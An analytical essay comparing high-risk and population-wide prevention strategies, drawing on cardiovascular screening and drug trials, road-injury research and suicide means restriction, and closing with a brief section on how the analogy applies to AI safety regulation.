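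Checks did, however, appear to save some lives in trials of older people and in one analysis of men with very high blood pressure, although that analysis compared the men with patients from an earlier period. In one of the trials that found a benefit, the Danish VIVA trial of 50,156 people, screening led to treatment, and people in the screened group were about twice as likely as others to start drugs to lower cholesterol or prevent clots. But checks did not reduce smoking or drinking in seven of eight trials that measured them.

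England adopted health checks nationally without a randomised trial. Since 2009, its National Health Service has invited people aged 40 to 74 without known cardiovascular disease to a check every five years. According to Feigin and colleagues, the programme cost £450 million in 2015 and, by one evaluation's estimate, prevented one cardiovascular event a year for every 4,762 people who attended.

Saund, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) reported a much more favourable estimate in *Association of the NHS Health Check with all-cause mortality*. They analysed the records of 158,645 patients in Lambeth, an inner London borough. After adjusting for age, smoking, deprivation and many other differences, they found that patients who had attended at least one check had a 32% lower risk of death than those who had attended none.

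The check probably didn't cause all of that. Cardiovascular disease accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths in the United Kingdom, so even a check that prevented every heart attack and stroke would probably not reduce total deaths by a third. A check can help with other diseases too, but the randomised trials show no sign of a benefit near this size. People who accept an invitation to a health check are probably healthier or more careful in ways that medical records miss. Saund and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference could explain the whole result only if it were linked to both attendance and death by a risk ratio of at least 2.3, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Other observational studies have the same problem. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese study of 625,279 older adults in which people who had regular checks were 56% less likely to die.

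*Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether treating high-risk people would improve the health of a whole community. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 villages in northern China and trained the doctors there to find people at high risk, see them every month and prescribe blood pressure drugs. The doctors enrolled 5,654 patients, whose average systolic pressure (the higher figure in a reading) fell from 155 to 135 mm Hg. But when the researchers surveyed random samples of older villagers after two years, average blood pressure was no lower in the 60 villages than in the other 60.

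Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy with some arithmetic. About a third of the older villagers were at high risk, and only about half of those were getting regular care. So the most that a fall of 19.8 mm Hg among patients could do for the average was:

19.8 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 3.3 mm Hg.

Care also improved in the comparison villages, perhaps because the same county authorities managed the doctors in both groups. The researchers think this halved the difference again, to about 1.65 mm Hg. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 4.3, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size.

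Both halves of the result are open to doubt. Part of the fall among patients was not due to treatment, because the doctors enrolled many of them after a high reading, and unusually high readings tend to be lower next time anyway. The doctors also recorded the readings themselves and earned bonuses for good performance. But a community's average blood pressure understates the benefit of treating high-risk people. Lowering one stroke survivor's pressure by 20 points prevents more illness than lowering that of 20 healthy neighbours by one point each, yet both change the average by the same amount.

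### Why drug trials look so much better

Large randomised trials leave little doubt that some drugs prevent heart attacks. In trials of statins, each reduction of 1 mmol/l in LDL cholesterol lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. Feigin and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 trials of blood-pressure drugs, with 358,707 participants. The drugs reduced major cardiovascular events, and the proportional reduction was similar whatever a person's starting blood pressure.

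Three newer trials tested drugs mostly on people who had not had a heart attack or stroke. HOPE-3 assigned 12,705 people at intermediate risk to a statin, blood pressure drugs, both or neither. TIPS-3 and PolyIran tested a polypill, a single tablet combining several such drugs. In a pooled analysis of 18,162 participants from the three trials, people on combination treatment had nearly 40% fewer major cardiovascular events over about five years.

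Feigin and colleagues conclude from this evidence that doctors should stop reserving drugs for people above a risk threshold. HOPE-3 supports this conclusion less fully than they suggest. The statin helped all groups of participants, but the blood pressure drugs clearly helped only those whose pressure was high to begin with. Even if a drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, people at high risk gain the most from it, which is a reason to treat them first.

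The drug trials and the screening trials can both be right, because they measure different things. HOPE-3 admitted only people who had already shown over several weeks that they would take the tablets. Inter99 counted everyone who got an invitation, including the half who ignored it. Suppose that high-risk people account for half of all cases, that half of them come to be screened, that half of those start a drug and keep taking it, and that the drug cuts their risk by 30%. The programme would then prevent this share of cases:

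0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3.75%.

A trial the size of Inter99 could easily miss that. A programme can therefore appear useless even though its treatment works, and it may need better follow-up rather than a different treatment.

### Persuading whole communities

The best-known population programme began in 1972 in North Karelia, a province of eastern Finland with one of the highest rates of heart disease in the world. The organisers ran health education campaigns, trained local doctors and nurses, and worked with dairies, sausage makers and shops to put less saturated fat and salt in food. Over about 25 years, coronary deaths among working-age men in the province fell by more than 70%.

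Critics and defenders of the project disagree about how much of this decline it caused. The researchers had chosen the neighbouring province of Kuopio for comparison, and deaths fell steeply there too. In Finland as a whole, the decline over the same period was about 65%. Critics concluded that deaths would have fallen in North Karelia anyway. Defenders replied that the project's influence had spread, because people in Kuopio watched the same national television programmes and bought food from the same companies, and the government soon adopted the project's methods across the country. Both accounts fit the death rates, and with only two provinces to compare, nobody can tell which is right.

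Three American projects in the 1980s had better comparisons. Stanford's Five-City Project, the Minnesota Heart Health Program and the Pawtucket Heart Health Program in Rhode Island ran education campaigns in some towns for years and tracked similar towns without them. Stanford's team recorded modest improvements in smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. In Minnesota and Pawtucket, most differences between towns were small or didn't last. None of the projects clearly reduced heart disease or deaths beyond the decline already under way everywhere.

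The campaigns could change the behaviour of people they reached directly. Wang and colleagues report that in a Minnesota project study of 847 people, those who received screening and education burned 3,081 kilocalories a week in exercise, compared with 2,401 for the others. But most residents of a town never attend a class, and people in the comparison towns were getting much the same advice from newspapers and their doctors.

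So persuasion had weak effects on heart disease whether researchers aimed it at high-risk men, as in MRFIT, or at whole towns.

### Changing products and rules

Governments and food companies can also lower a population's exposure without relying on each person's effort. Denmark banned industrial trans fats (hardened vegetable oils that raise the risk of heart disease), and Finland halved the salt in processed food. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* calls such measures "structural" and those that rely on personal effort "agentic".

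The evidence that such measures prevent disease comes mostly from comparing places or periods. After some counties in New York State restricted trans fats in restaurants, hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke fell by about 6% more than in counties without restrictions. In England, the average person's salt intake fell by about 15% between 2003 and 2011 as manufacturers gradually changed their recipes. Average blood pressure and deaths from stroke also fell, but smoking and medical treatment were changing too, so lower salt intake explains only part of those declines.

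Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006. Hospital admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies then fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. The larger fall among people who had never smoked suggests less exposure to other people's smoke. In England, which had no ban yet, admissions fell by only about 4% over the same period. But when England introduced its own ban in 2007, researchers estimated that it reduced admissions by only about 2%. The evidence that bans reduce these admissions is fairly strong, but the Scottish figures are probably at the high end.

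Salt substitutes have much stronger support, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study enrolled 20,995 people in 600 villages, in the same five Chinese provinces where Chen and colleagues had trained village doctors. Participants in half of the villages received a salt in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the sodium chloride. They could use it without attending a clinic or remembering to take tablets. Over about five years, they had 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths than participants who kept using ordinary salt.

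That trial combined both sides of Rose's distinction, because it changed a product but only for people at high risk. Every participant either had a history of stroke or was at least 60 with high blood pressure. The result is good evidence for changing products, but it doesn't show how much healthy younger people would gain. The trial also excluded people with serious kidney disease, for whom potassium can be dangerous, but a nationwide change in salt would reach them.

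### Dividing the credit

Researchers can also start with the fall in deaths and work backwards to its causes. IMPACT, a spreadsheet model that Simon Capewell and colleagues developed in the 1990s, estimates how much of a fall in coronary deaths came from medical treatment and how much came from changes in risk factors (in the medical sense).

Ford and colleagues applied it to the United States. If death rates had stayed at their 1980 level, 341,745 more Americans would have died of coronary heart disease in 2000 than actually did. The model estimates how many of those deaths each treatment prevented. For example, about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 went to hospital with a heart attack in 2000. Hospitals gave 84% of them aspirin, which cuts the risk of dying within a year by about 15%, and that risk was 5.4%. So aspirin prevented:

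102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054 = 696 deaths.

For risk factors, the model starts with deaths in 1980. Among women aged 55 to 64 there were 26,352, and the group's average systolic pressure fell by 3.09 mm Hg over the next 20 years. Earlier research had found that each 1 mm Hg reduces the logarithm of the death rate by 0.035, which gives:

(1 − e^(−0.035 × 3.09)) × 26,352 = 2,701 deaths prevented.

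Added together, such estimates attribute 47% of the fall in deaths to treatment and 44% to changes in risk factors, leaving 9% unexplained. Among the risk factors, lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and less smoking contributed the most, while rising obesity and diabetes cancelled part of the gain.

The similar shares for treatment and risk factors don't compare Rose's two strategies, because the categories are different. About 35 of the 47 percentage points for treatment came from care for people who already had heart disease. Only about 12 points came from drugs for high blood pressure and from statins for people without heart disease, the part closest to Rose's high-risk strategy. The 44 points for risk factors cover every change outside drug treatment, whatever the cause. A man who quit smoking because of a tax counts the same as one whose doctor persuaded him. The model therefore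 shows that exposure across the population matters a great deal, but not which policies can change it.

The percentages also depend on uncertain inputs. For instance, Ford and colleagues assumed that half of patients without symptoms took their drugs properly. When they set every input to its lowest plausible value and then to its highest, their estimate of the deaths prevented by treatment ranged from 58,065 to 347,395. The upper figure is larger than the whole decline in deaths. For risk factors, the range was 117,165 to 198,360.

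The answer changes if you count years of life instead of deaths, even with the same inputs. *Why choice of metric matters in public health analyses* (Gouda, Critchley and colleagues, 2012) showed this for four pairs of studies. The percentages here leave out the unexplained part of each decline.

| Country and period | Risk factors' share of deaths prevented | Risk factors' share of life-years gained | Years gained per death prevented by treatment | Years gained per death prevented by risk-factor change |
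|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–2000 | 48% | 65% | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Ireland, 1985–2000 | 52.5% | 69% | 8.8 | 18 |
| England and Wales, 1981–2000 | 58% | 79% | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| Scotland, 1975–1994 | 59% | 75% | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Treatment often saves someone who is already ill and may die a few years later, while a change in risk factors can prevent the illness. In the American model, a healthy 60-year-old man can expect to live another 19.9 years, compared with 9.7 for one who has survived a heart attack. Gouda and colleagues prefer to count life-years for this reason, and consider their estimates for risk factors conservative. But a man who narrowly avoids a heart attack at 60 may well be less healthy than the average man of that age, in which case the model overestimates how long he will live.

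*Analysing Recent Socioeconomic Trends in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality in England, 2000–2007* also notes that treatment accounts for a growing share of the decline in deaths in models of more recent periods. The results for 1980 to 2000 come from a time when many people still smoked and statins were new. A country where few people smoke today has less to gain from tobacco control.

### Effects on inequality

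Poorer people have more heart disease, so a measure that lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion prevents more cases among them. Programmes that depend on personal effort tend to prevent more cases among richer people. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* describes how people with less money or education are more likely to drop out at every step, from attending a screening to still taking the tablets years later. In a seven-year German programme of advice from professionals and the media, high cholesterol became less common only in the upper social groups. After Scotland's smoking ban, by contrast, hospital admissions for heart problems fell about equally across social groups.

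The essay argues for population measures, but some evidence is less favourable to its case. Smoking fell overall in Ontario under strict tobacco laws, but 34% of adults who hadn't finished secondary school still smoked, compared with 11% of those with a bachelor's degree. Screening also doesn't have to favour the rich. In Lambeth, 17.6% of the people who attended a health check lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods, compared with 18.6% of those who did not attend.

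### The missing trial

Feigin and colleagues searched for research on the high-risk strategy from 1990 to August 2023 and screened 13,789 publications. They found no randomised trial of the strategy itself, as opposed to the drugs it uses. Guidelines around the world had adopted it based on observational studies and models.

The closest thing to a test of the strategy was the Million Hearts Model, a randomised trial in the United States that paid some medical organisations to assess and reduce their patients' cardiovascular risk. First heart attacks and strokes fell. Feigin and colleagues don't count it as a direct test, partly because a third of the organisations never supplied risk estimates. Their objection is a fair reason not to treat the trial as proof, but it is still some evidence for the strategy.

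Their standard would also rule out most population measures, since nobody has randomly assigned countries to ban trans fats or smoking in bars. Nobody has tested the full package that Feigin and colleagues recommend instead, which includes population-wide policies, motivational tools such as phone apps and wider use of polypills. The lack of a trial justifies less confidence in the high-risk strategy, but it gives no particular support to the alternatives.

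A government deciding whether to spend its next £100 million on finding high-risk patients or on changing the food supply still has no trial that compares the two. Wang and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from the trials of health checks, that services should concentrate on older people and those at high risk, but they based it mainly on a few trials and subgroups. *Health program for prEvention of cardiovascuLar disEases* describes a trial in Catalonia that will measure heart disease and deaths among people aged 50 to 74 after doctors add a test for narrowed leg arteries to the usual risk score. It needs about 20,000 people in each group to detect a 10% reduction. Both groups will have had the usual risk assessment, so the trial can only show whether adding the test helps.

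## What reduced deaths from injury?

In the first half of the twentieth century, accident prevention mostly meant identifying the people who had accidents. This was a high-risk strategy in Rose's sense, and it could work only if someone could predict who would have an accident.

### The search for accident-prone people

During the First World War, two researchers found that a small share of the workers at a British munitions factory had most of the accidents. They attributed this to personality, although they hadn't studied anyone's personality. *Accident Proneness* (Rodgers and Blanchard, 1993) describes the decades of research that followed. Farmer and Chambers (1939) tested 128 bus drivers on coordination, intelligence and mechanical aptitude and tracked their accidents for five years. None of the test scores correlated significantly with accidents. They then compared the best and worst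 scorers on the coordination test, found differences in three of the five years, and declared accident proneness "an established fact". In the 1970s, researchers used a set of personality measures to correctly sort 86% of a sample of military pilots by whether they had contributed to an accident. When the same team repeated the exercise a year later, the findings did not replicate for any of the traits.

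A few people will have several accidents even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose that 1,000 drivers average 0.2 accidents each over some period and differ only in luck. About 819 will have no accidents, 164 will have one, and 17 or 18 will have two or more. Those 17 or 18 drivers have 18% of the accidents, so they look dangerous. But in the next period they will be no more likely than anyone else to have an accident, and taking them off the road would prevent less than 2% of accidents.

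Real drivers do differ. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* cites a meta-analysis in which repeated injuries were more common than chance would produce, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40. Some of that excess comes from exposure, since a courier has more opportunities to crash than someone who drives once a week. Rodgers and Blanchard accept that some people have repeated accidents, but report that the people in this group mostly change over time, so removing them would not lower accident rates by much.

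Driving records predict accidents better than personality tests do, though still not well. In *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk*, Gebers (1999) used four years of records on about 140,000 Californians to predict who would have an accident in the following four. Each earlier accident raised the odds of another by 30%, and each traffic citation raised them by 10%. The most accurate model flagged roughly 17% of all drivers and identified 27.6% of those who went on to have an accident. Flagging the same number of drivers at random would have identified about 17%.

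The 10,000 drivers whom that model ranked as riskiest later had 4,206 accidents, out of at least 25,856 in the whole sample. If California had taken all 10,000 off the road, it would have prevented at most 16% of the accidents, and at least 5,794 of those drivers would have lost their licences even though they were not going to have an accident.

That is a poor basis for a road-safety policy, but a state still has reason to act against its worst drivers. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, reviewed California's vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024 and found that the state routinely let people with long records of drink-driving, crashes and speeding keep driving. Some killed again after a first fatal crash. Such records are good grounds for suspending a licence. But the investigation started with drivers who had killed someone, so we can't learn from it how many people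 with similar records never killed anyone.

### Teaching and persuading drivers

Another option was to make every driver more careful. The largest trial of driver education began in the late 1970s in DeKalb County, Georgia, where researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 secondary-school students to an intensive course, a short course or no school course. Students who took the intensive course had somewhat fewer crashes in their first months of driving, but the benefit soon faded. They also got their licences earlier, so they spent more time at risk of a crash. Across all students assigned to the intensive course, there was no lasting reduction in crashes.

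Later research has also not shown that driver training prevents crashes. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of systematic reviews, reports that neither school-based driver education (three randomised trials) nor further training for licensed drivers (24 trials) reduced crashes. American states that require training have lower crash rates among new drivers, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, but no rigorous trial has shown that the training is the reason. That paper describes a trial in Pennsylvania that will randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons, online training in spotting hazards, or an unrelated safety course.

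Advertising did no better. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes a seat belt campaign that researchers tested in a town with two separate television cables. Households on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made advertisements but wore seat belts no more often than before. A national version would have cost about seven million dollars.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

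William Haddon, a doctor who led the US federal road-safety agency in the 1960s, thought researchers had misidentified the cause of injury. In malaria, the agent that does the damage is a parasite, and the mosquito only carries it. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon argued that the agent of most injuries is energy, such as mechanical energy in a crash, heat in a burn, or electricity in an electrocution. A car or a falling rock carries the energy, as a mosquito carries the parasite. The psychologist James Gibson had reached the same conclusion a few months before Haddon.

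Energy injures people when it reaches the body faster than the body can absorb it. Hugh De Haven, whose work in the 1940s inspired much of Haddon's, studied people who had survived long falls. He found that the body can withstand far more force than people had assumed, provided the force is brief and well spread. In a later experiment, the researcher John Stapp, strapped into a seat, slowed from 632 mph to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about 20 times the force of gravity (20 *g*).

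The physics of an ordinary crash shows why this matters. A body that stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of:

*a = v² / 2d*

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) hits a wall. A driver wearing a seat belt slows down with the car as its front crumples, and might take 60 centimetres to stop, decelerating at about 15 *g*. A driver without a belt keeps moving until he hits the steering wheel or windscreen, and might then stop in 5 centimetres, at more than 180 *g*. The difference comes from the seat belt, not from how either person was driving.

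Haddon listed ten general ways to reduce the damage from any hazard. The examples are his.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Not producing plutonium |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower vehicle speeds |
| 3. Prevent its release | Bolting the roofs of mines |
| 4. Change how fast or where it is released | Brakes |
| 5. Separate it from people in time or space | Walkways over hazards |
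| 6. Put a barrier in between | Childproof caps on poisons |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away |
| 8. Make people more resistant | Immunisation |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Freeing trapped miners |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation |

Only a few of these involve persuading people to be careful. Runyan and Baker note in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that most of them change the environment, which protects whole populations without requiring individuals to do anything.

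### One crash in nine parts

Haddon also devised a table, now called the Haddon matrix, that divides an injury into what happens before, during and after the event, and then into the parts played by the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose that a 19-year-old who has been drinking drives home on a wet country road, takes a bend too fast, skids into a utility pole and dies of blood loss. The matrix for this crash might look like this:

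| | Driver | Car | Road and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Drunk, with little experience of driving at night | Worn tyres, no system to correct a skid | An unmarked bend, a bar that kept serving him |
| During | No seat belt | No airbag, a rigid steering column | A solid pole beside the road, no guardrail |
| After | Heavy bleeding | Doors that jam and slow the rescue | An ambulance that takes 40 minutes |

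The police would probably report, correctly, that drunk driving caused this crash, but a seat belt, a guardrail or a faster ambulance might each have saved the driver even though he was drunk. Baker and Haddon conclude that the importance of a cause shouldn't decide which countermeasure to choose. When they wrote, half to three quarters of drivers killed in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. Airbags and guardrails could still be a better investment than campaigns against drinking, because they also protect people in crashes caused by inexperience, a burst tyre or ice.

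Haddon warned that the matrix was an aid to thinking, not a formula. Choosing which of the nine boxes to spend money on still requires knowing what each measure costs and how well it works. In general, he strongly preferred what he called passive measures, which protect people without any action on their part, to active ones, which people have to remember every time.

### Safer cars and seat-belt laws

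The first US federal safety standards for new cars took effect in 1968. Their requirements included seat belts and steering columns that collapse instead of spearing the driver. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the federal road-safety agency, Kahane (2015) estimated that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

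The method starts with the number of people who died and calculates how many would have died without the safety technologies. Kahane gives the example of 381 belted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags and collapsible steering columns. Airbags reduce the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without airbags there would have been 381 / (1 − 0.253) = 510 deaths. Belts reduce the risk by 42%, so without airbags or belts there would have been 879. Collapsible columns reduce it by 12.1%, so without any of the three there would have been 1,000. Together, the three technologies saved 619 people.

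The total depends on how accurate those percentages are, and the agency was assessing the results of its own rules. The split between technologies also depends on the order in which the model removes them. The model's estimate for seat belts is 15,485 lives saved in 2012, while the agency's official figure, based only on what would have happened if nobody had buckled up, is 12,174. By either figure, seat belts saved far more lives than frontal airbags, which came second with 2,930.

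This doesn't fit well with Haddon's preference for passive measures, because a seat belt is an active measure and an airbag is a passive one. He and Baker had good reason to doubt that people would wear belts. Warning buzzers in 1972 cars had made no substantial difference. 1974 cars wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts. About half of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in other cars, but motorists hated the system and Congress stopped the government from requiring it. Laws requiring people to wear belts finally worked. Most of the belts had already been in cars for years, but as states passed these laws, the number of lives saved each year by vehicle safety technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988.

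Cars weren't the only thing that improved. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicles and belt use, and a further 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and an ageing population. (The two multiply: 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19, which is the 19% that remained.)

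### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal standards had saved no lives on balance, because people have less reason to drive carefully when a crash is less likely to kill them. He used data from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that the actual total was about the same. Fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying, which is what you would expect if drivers had become more reckless.

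Kahane's figures allow a rough test of this. Between 1983 and 2012, the risk attributable to vehicles roughly halved, from 87 to 44 on an index set to 100 in 1955. If drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit by driving worse, the index for everything else would have had to double, all else being equal. It fell from 51 to 43. Better roads and less drunk driving could have masked some extra recklessness, but their effect would have to be enormous for Peltzman's full claim to hold. Pedestrian deaths don't support the claim either. Baker and Haddon put them at 10,000 a year in the early 1970s, and by 2012 there were fewer than 5,000, though Americans were also walking less.

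In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws using data on belt use from every state. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the benefit was clearly smaller than the federal agency had assumed, so official estimates of lives saved may be too high.

The evidence for Peltzman's idea is stronger in some narrower cases. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted antilock brakes to part of its fleet, and those taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Observers reported that the drivers with antilock brakes braked harder and took corners more sharply. A plausible explanation is that drivers adjust to better brakes because they feel the effect every day, whereas they don't feel the effect of a collapsible steering column unless they crash.

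### Vision Zero

Sweden built its national road safety policy on ideas much like Haddon's. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The policy is based on the view that drivers will always make mistakes, so the people who design roads and vehicles share responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. Under the policy, cars should travel no faster than about 30 km/h where they mix with pedestrians. Sweden also put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so that a driver who drifted across would hit a cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Deaths on those roads fell by around 80%.

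The evidence for the barriers is much better than the evidence for Vision Zero as a whole. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 266 in 2010, but the government badly missed its target of halving them by 2007. Deaths in Great Britain, which had no such policy, also roughly halved over the same period, from about 3,600 to 1,850.

### Measures for high-risk drivers

Some measures that single out dangerous drivers do work. Graduated licences restrict new drivers at first, for example by banning them from driving late at night or with several teenage passengers, and lift the restrictions as they gain experience. Licensing offices can easily select these drivers because they know who is new. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states over two decades and found that the strongest programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers. However,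 the rate was 12% higher among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers waited until the rules no longer applied to them and then started with no experience. Across ages 16 to 19, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Graduated licences protect the youngest drivers, but they may postpone some deaths rather than prevent them.

Courts can also order convicted drink-drivers to fit an ignition lock, which prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Repeat arrests fall by roughly two thirds while the lock is in place, but the effect largely disappears once it is removed.

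The break-even rule for high-risk prevention can be used to estimate how many fatal drunk-driving crashes ignition locks could prevent. In 2012, only about 7% of the drunk drivers in fatal American crashes had a drink-driving conviction from the previous three years. If every convicted driver had a lock, and locks reduced crashes by 67%, as they do arrests, they would prevent 0.07 × 0.67, or about 5%, of those crashes. Studies that compare states report larger effects. Laws requiring locks for all convicted drivers are associated with 7% to 15% less fatal drunk driving. Perhaps the prospect of a lock deters people who have never been convicted, or perhaps the states that passed these laws also took other measures against drunk driving. Either way, the locks are worth having, but most drunk drivers who kill someone would not have had one, because they had no recent conviction.

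### Suicide prevention

Doctors have even more trouble predicting suicide than licensing offices have predicting crashes. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of psychiatric patients, following them for an average of roughly five years. About 95% of the patients classed as high risk did not die by suicide in that time, and nearly half of the suicides were among patients classed as low risk. People in distress need care whatever their score, but a programme that relied on predicting who will die by suicide would miss many of those who do.

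Restricting access to a common, lethal suicide method doesn't require identifying who is at risk. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains why it might save lives: suicidal crises are usually short, and many people prefer one method, so an obstacle can delay an attempt until the crisis passes. The obvious objection is that people will use another method.

Britain tested this by accident. Until the 1960s, the gas in British homes came from coal and contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually replaced it with gas that didn't, mainly for reasons unrelated to suicide. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of this and similar changes. Their figures for eight places (with shares calculated from them) show very different outcomes:

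| Place and period | Gas suicides per 100,000 | All suicides per 100,000 | Gas as a share of suicides before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 4.2 to 0.2 | 9.1 to 8.2 | 46% |
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 10.4 to 1.8 | 24.2 to 16.2 | 43% |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 1.4 to 0.04 | 6.6 to 8.6 | 21% |
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 3.6 to 1.7 | 22.6 to 18.6 | 16% |
| Australia, 1960–1970 | 1.3 to 0.6 | 10.0 to 11.7 | 13% |
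| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 2.2 to 0.1 | 19.4 to 21.7 | 12% |
| Japan, 1969–1982 | 1.1 to 0.7 | 14.6 to 17.5 | 8% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 0.7 to 0.1 | 15.8 to 21.1 | 4% |

People usually cite England and Wales, where total suicides fell by a third, but the total rose in five of the other places. People switching methods can't explain all of that rise. In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods increased by about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so something else must have been pushing the rate up. Where gas accounted for only a small share of suicides, removing it could not have done much to offset such a trend. This explanation fits Scotland less well, because gas had accounted for nearly half of suicides there, and suicides by other methods rose by about three quarters as much as gas suicides fell.

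Across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines, Lim and colleagues found no significant association between the fall in suicides by the restricted method and the change in suicides by other methods. This suggests that most people don't switch methods, although it can't show what happened in any one country.

Figures from England and Wales support the same conclusion. *Suicide epidemics* reports that between 1919 and 1935, as gassing became more common, the suicide rate among men rose from 22.1 to 28.6 per 100,000. The rate for all other methods fell only slightly, from 21.0 to 20.1. If people who used gas would otherwise have used another method, the total rate should have stayed about the same.

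Sri Lanka deliberately restricted a method of suicide. In 1995 it had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, and most of those deaths were from pesticides. The government banned the most dangerous products in stages, and by 2005 the rate had fallen to 24. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that after three more bans between 2008 and 2011, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 in four years, while suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of pesticide regulation.

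The effect of Sri Lanka's pesticide bans depended on which products the government banned. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients admitted to hospital after poisoning themselves. After bans on highly hazardous products, the share of patients poisoned by pesticides who died fell by 67%. Bans on low-toxicity products did not reduce self-poisoning, and the death rate among patients rose afterwards.

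Much suffering remained even after the successful bans. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that the bans seem to have helped young men and older women most, and warned that restricting methods may not be enough for young women. The wider research is also weaker than its reputation suggests. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews and found support for pesticide bans and bridge barriers, but rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. Many of the reviews of barriers counted the same few bridges.

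### Coverage and mechanism are separate choices

Rose asked whom to cover. Injury prevention also raises the question of what to change. The two questions are easy to confuse because a measure that covers everyone sounds general and a measure for a few people sounds specific. But a pesticide ban covers a whole country and acts on one cause of death, while psychological tests for bus drivers cover a few people and aim to reduce carelessness in general.

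| | Acts on one specific mechanism | Tries to change behaviour in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers everyone** | Seat-belt laws, collapsible steering columns, cable barriers, pesticide bans | Driver education for all students, safety advertising |
| **Covers a high-risk group** | Ignition locks for convicted drink-drivers | Screening for accident-prone workers |

Most of the clear successes are in the left-hand column, whether they cover everyone or only a few people. Those that cover everyone have saved the most lives, because nobody had to predict who would need them. Exceptions include graduated licences, which protect 16-year-olds by limiting several dangers at once, and randomised workplace inspections, which have reduced injuries without focusing on one hazard.

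A specific mechanism can also be common to many causes. A seat belt only slows the body down with the car, but it does so whether the crash began with alcohol, ice or a burst tyre, because all of these kill through the same collision. Coal gas was just as specific. It accounted for 43% of suicides in England and Wales, where removing it probably saved thousands of people. In Belgium it accounted for 4%, so the same change could not have prevented more than that share.

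## Does the comparison with disease prevention hold for AI?

A heart disease programme has an obvious population, the people who might fall ill. AI safety work could define its population in several ways, and Rose's argument leads to a different conclusion for each.

### What plays the part of the population?

If the population is AI developers, a case is a company whose model contributes to a catastrophe. This version of the comparison favors concentrating on the few companies that build the most capable models. Much of Rose's objection to this high-risk strategy doesn't apply here, because the companies are well known, so no mass screening is needed to find them, and a law can require them to take part.

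The population could instead be all the AI systems in use. In Rose's figures on Down's syndrome, mothers at low risk had half the affected births. The same pattern among AI systems would favour rules for every product. Such rules are probably right for everyday harms such as bad medical advice. For catastrophes, the case for them depends on whether an ordinary system carries a small risk or none at all. If a customer-service chatbot can't help design a virus, deploying a million of them doesn't make that catastrophe more likely.

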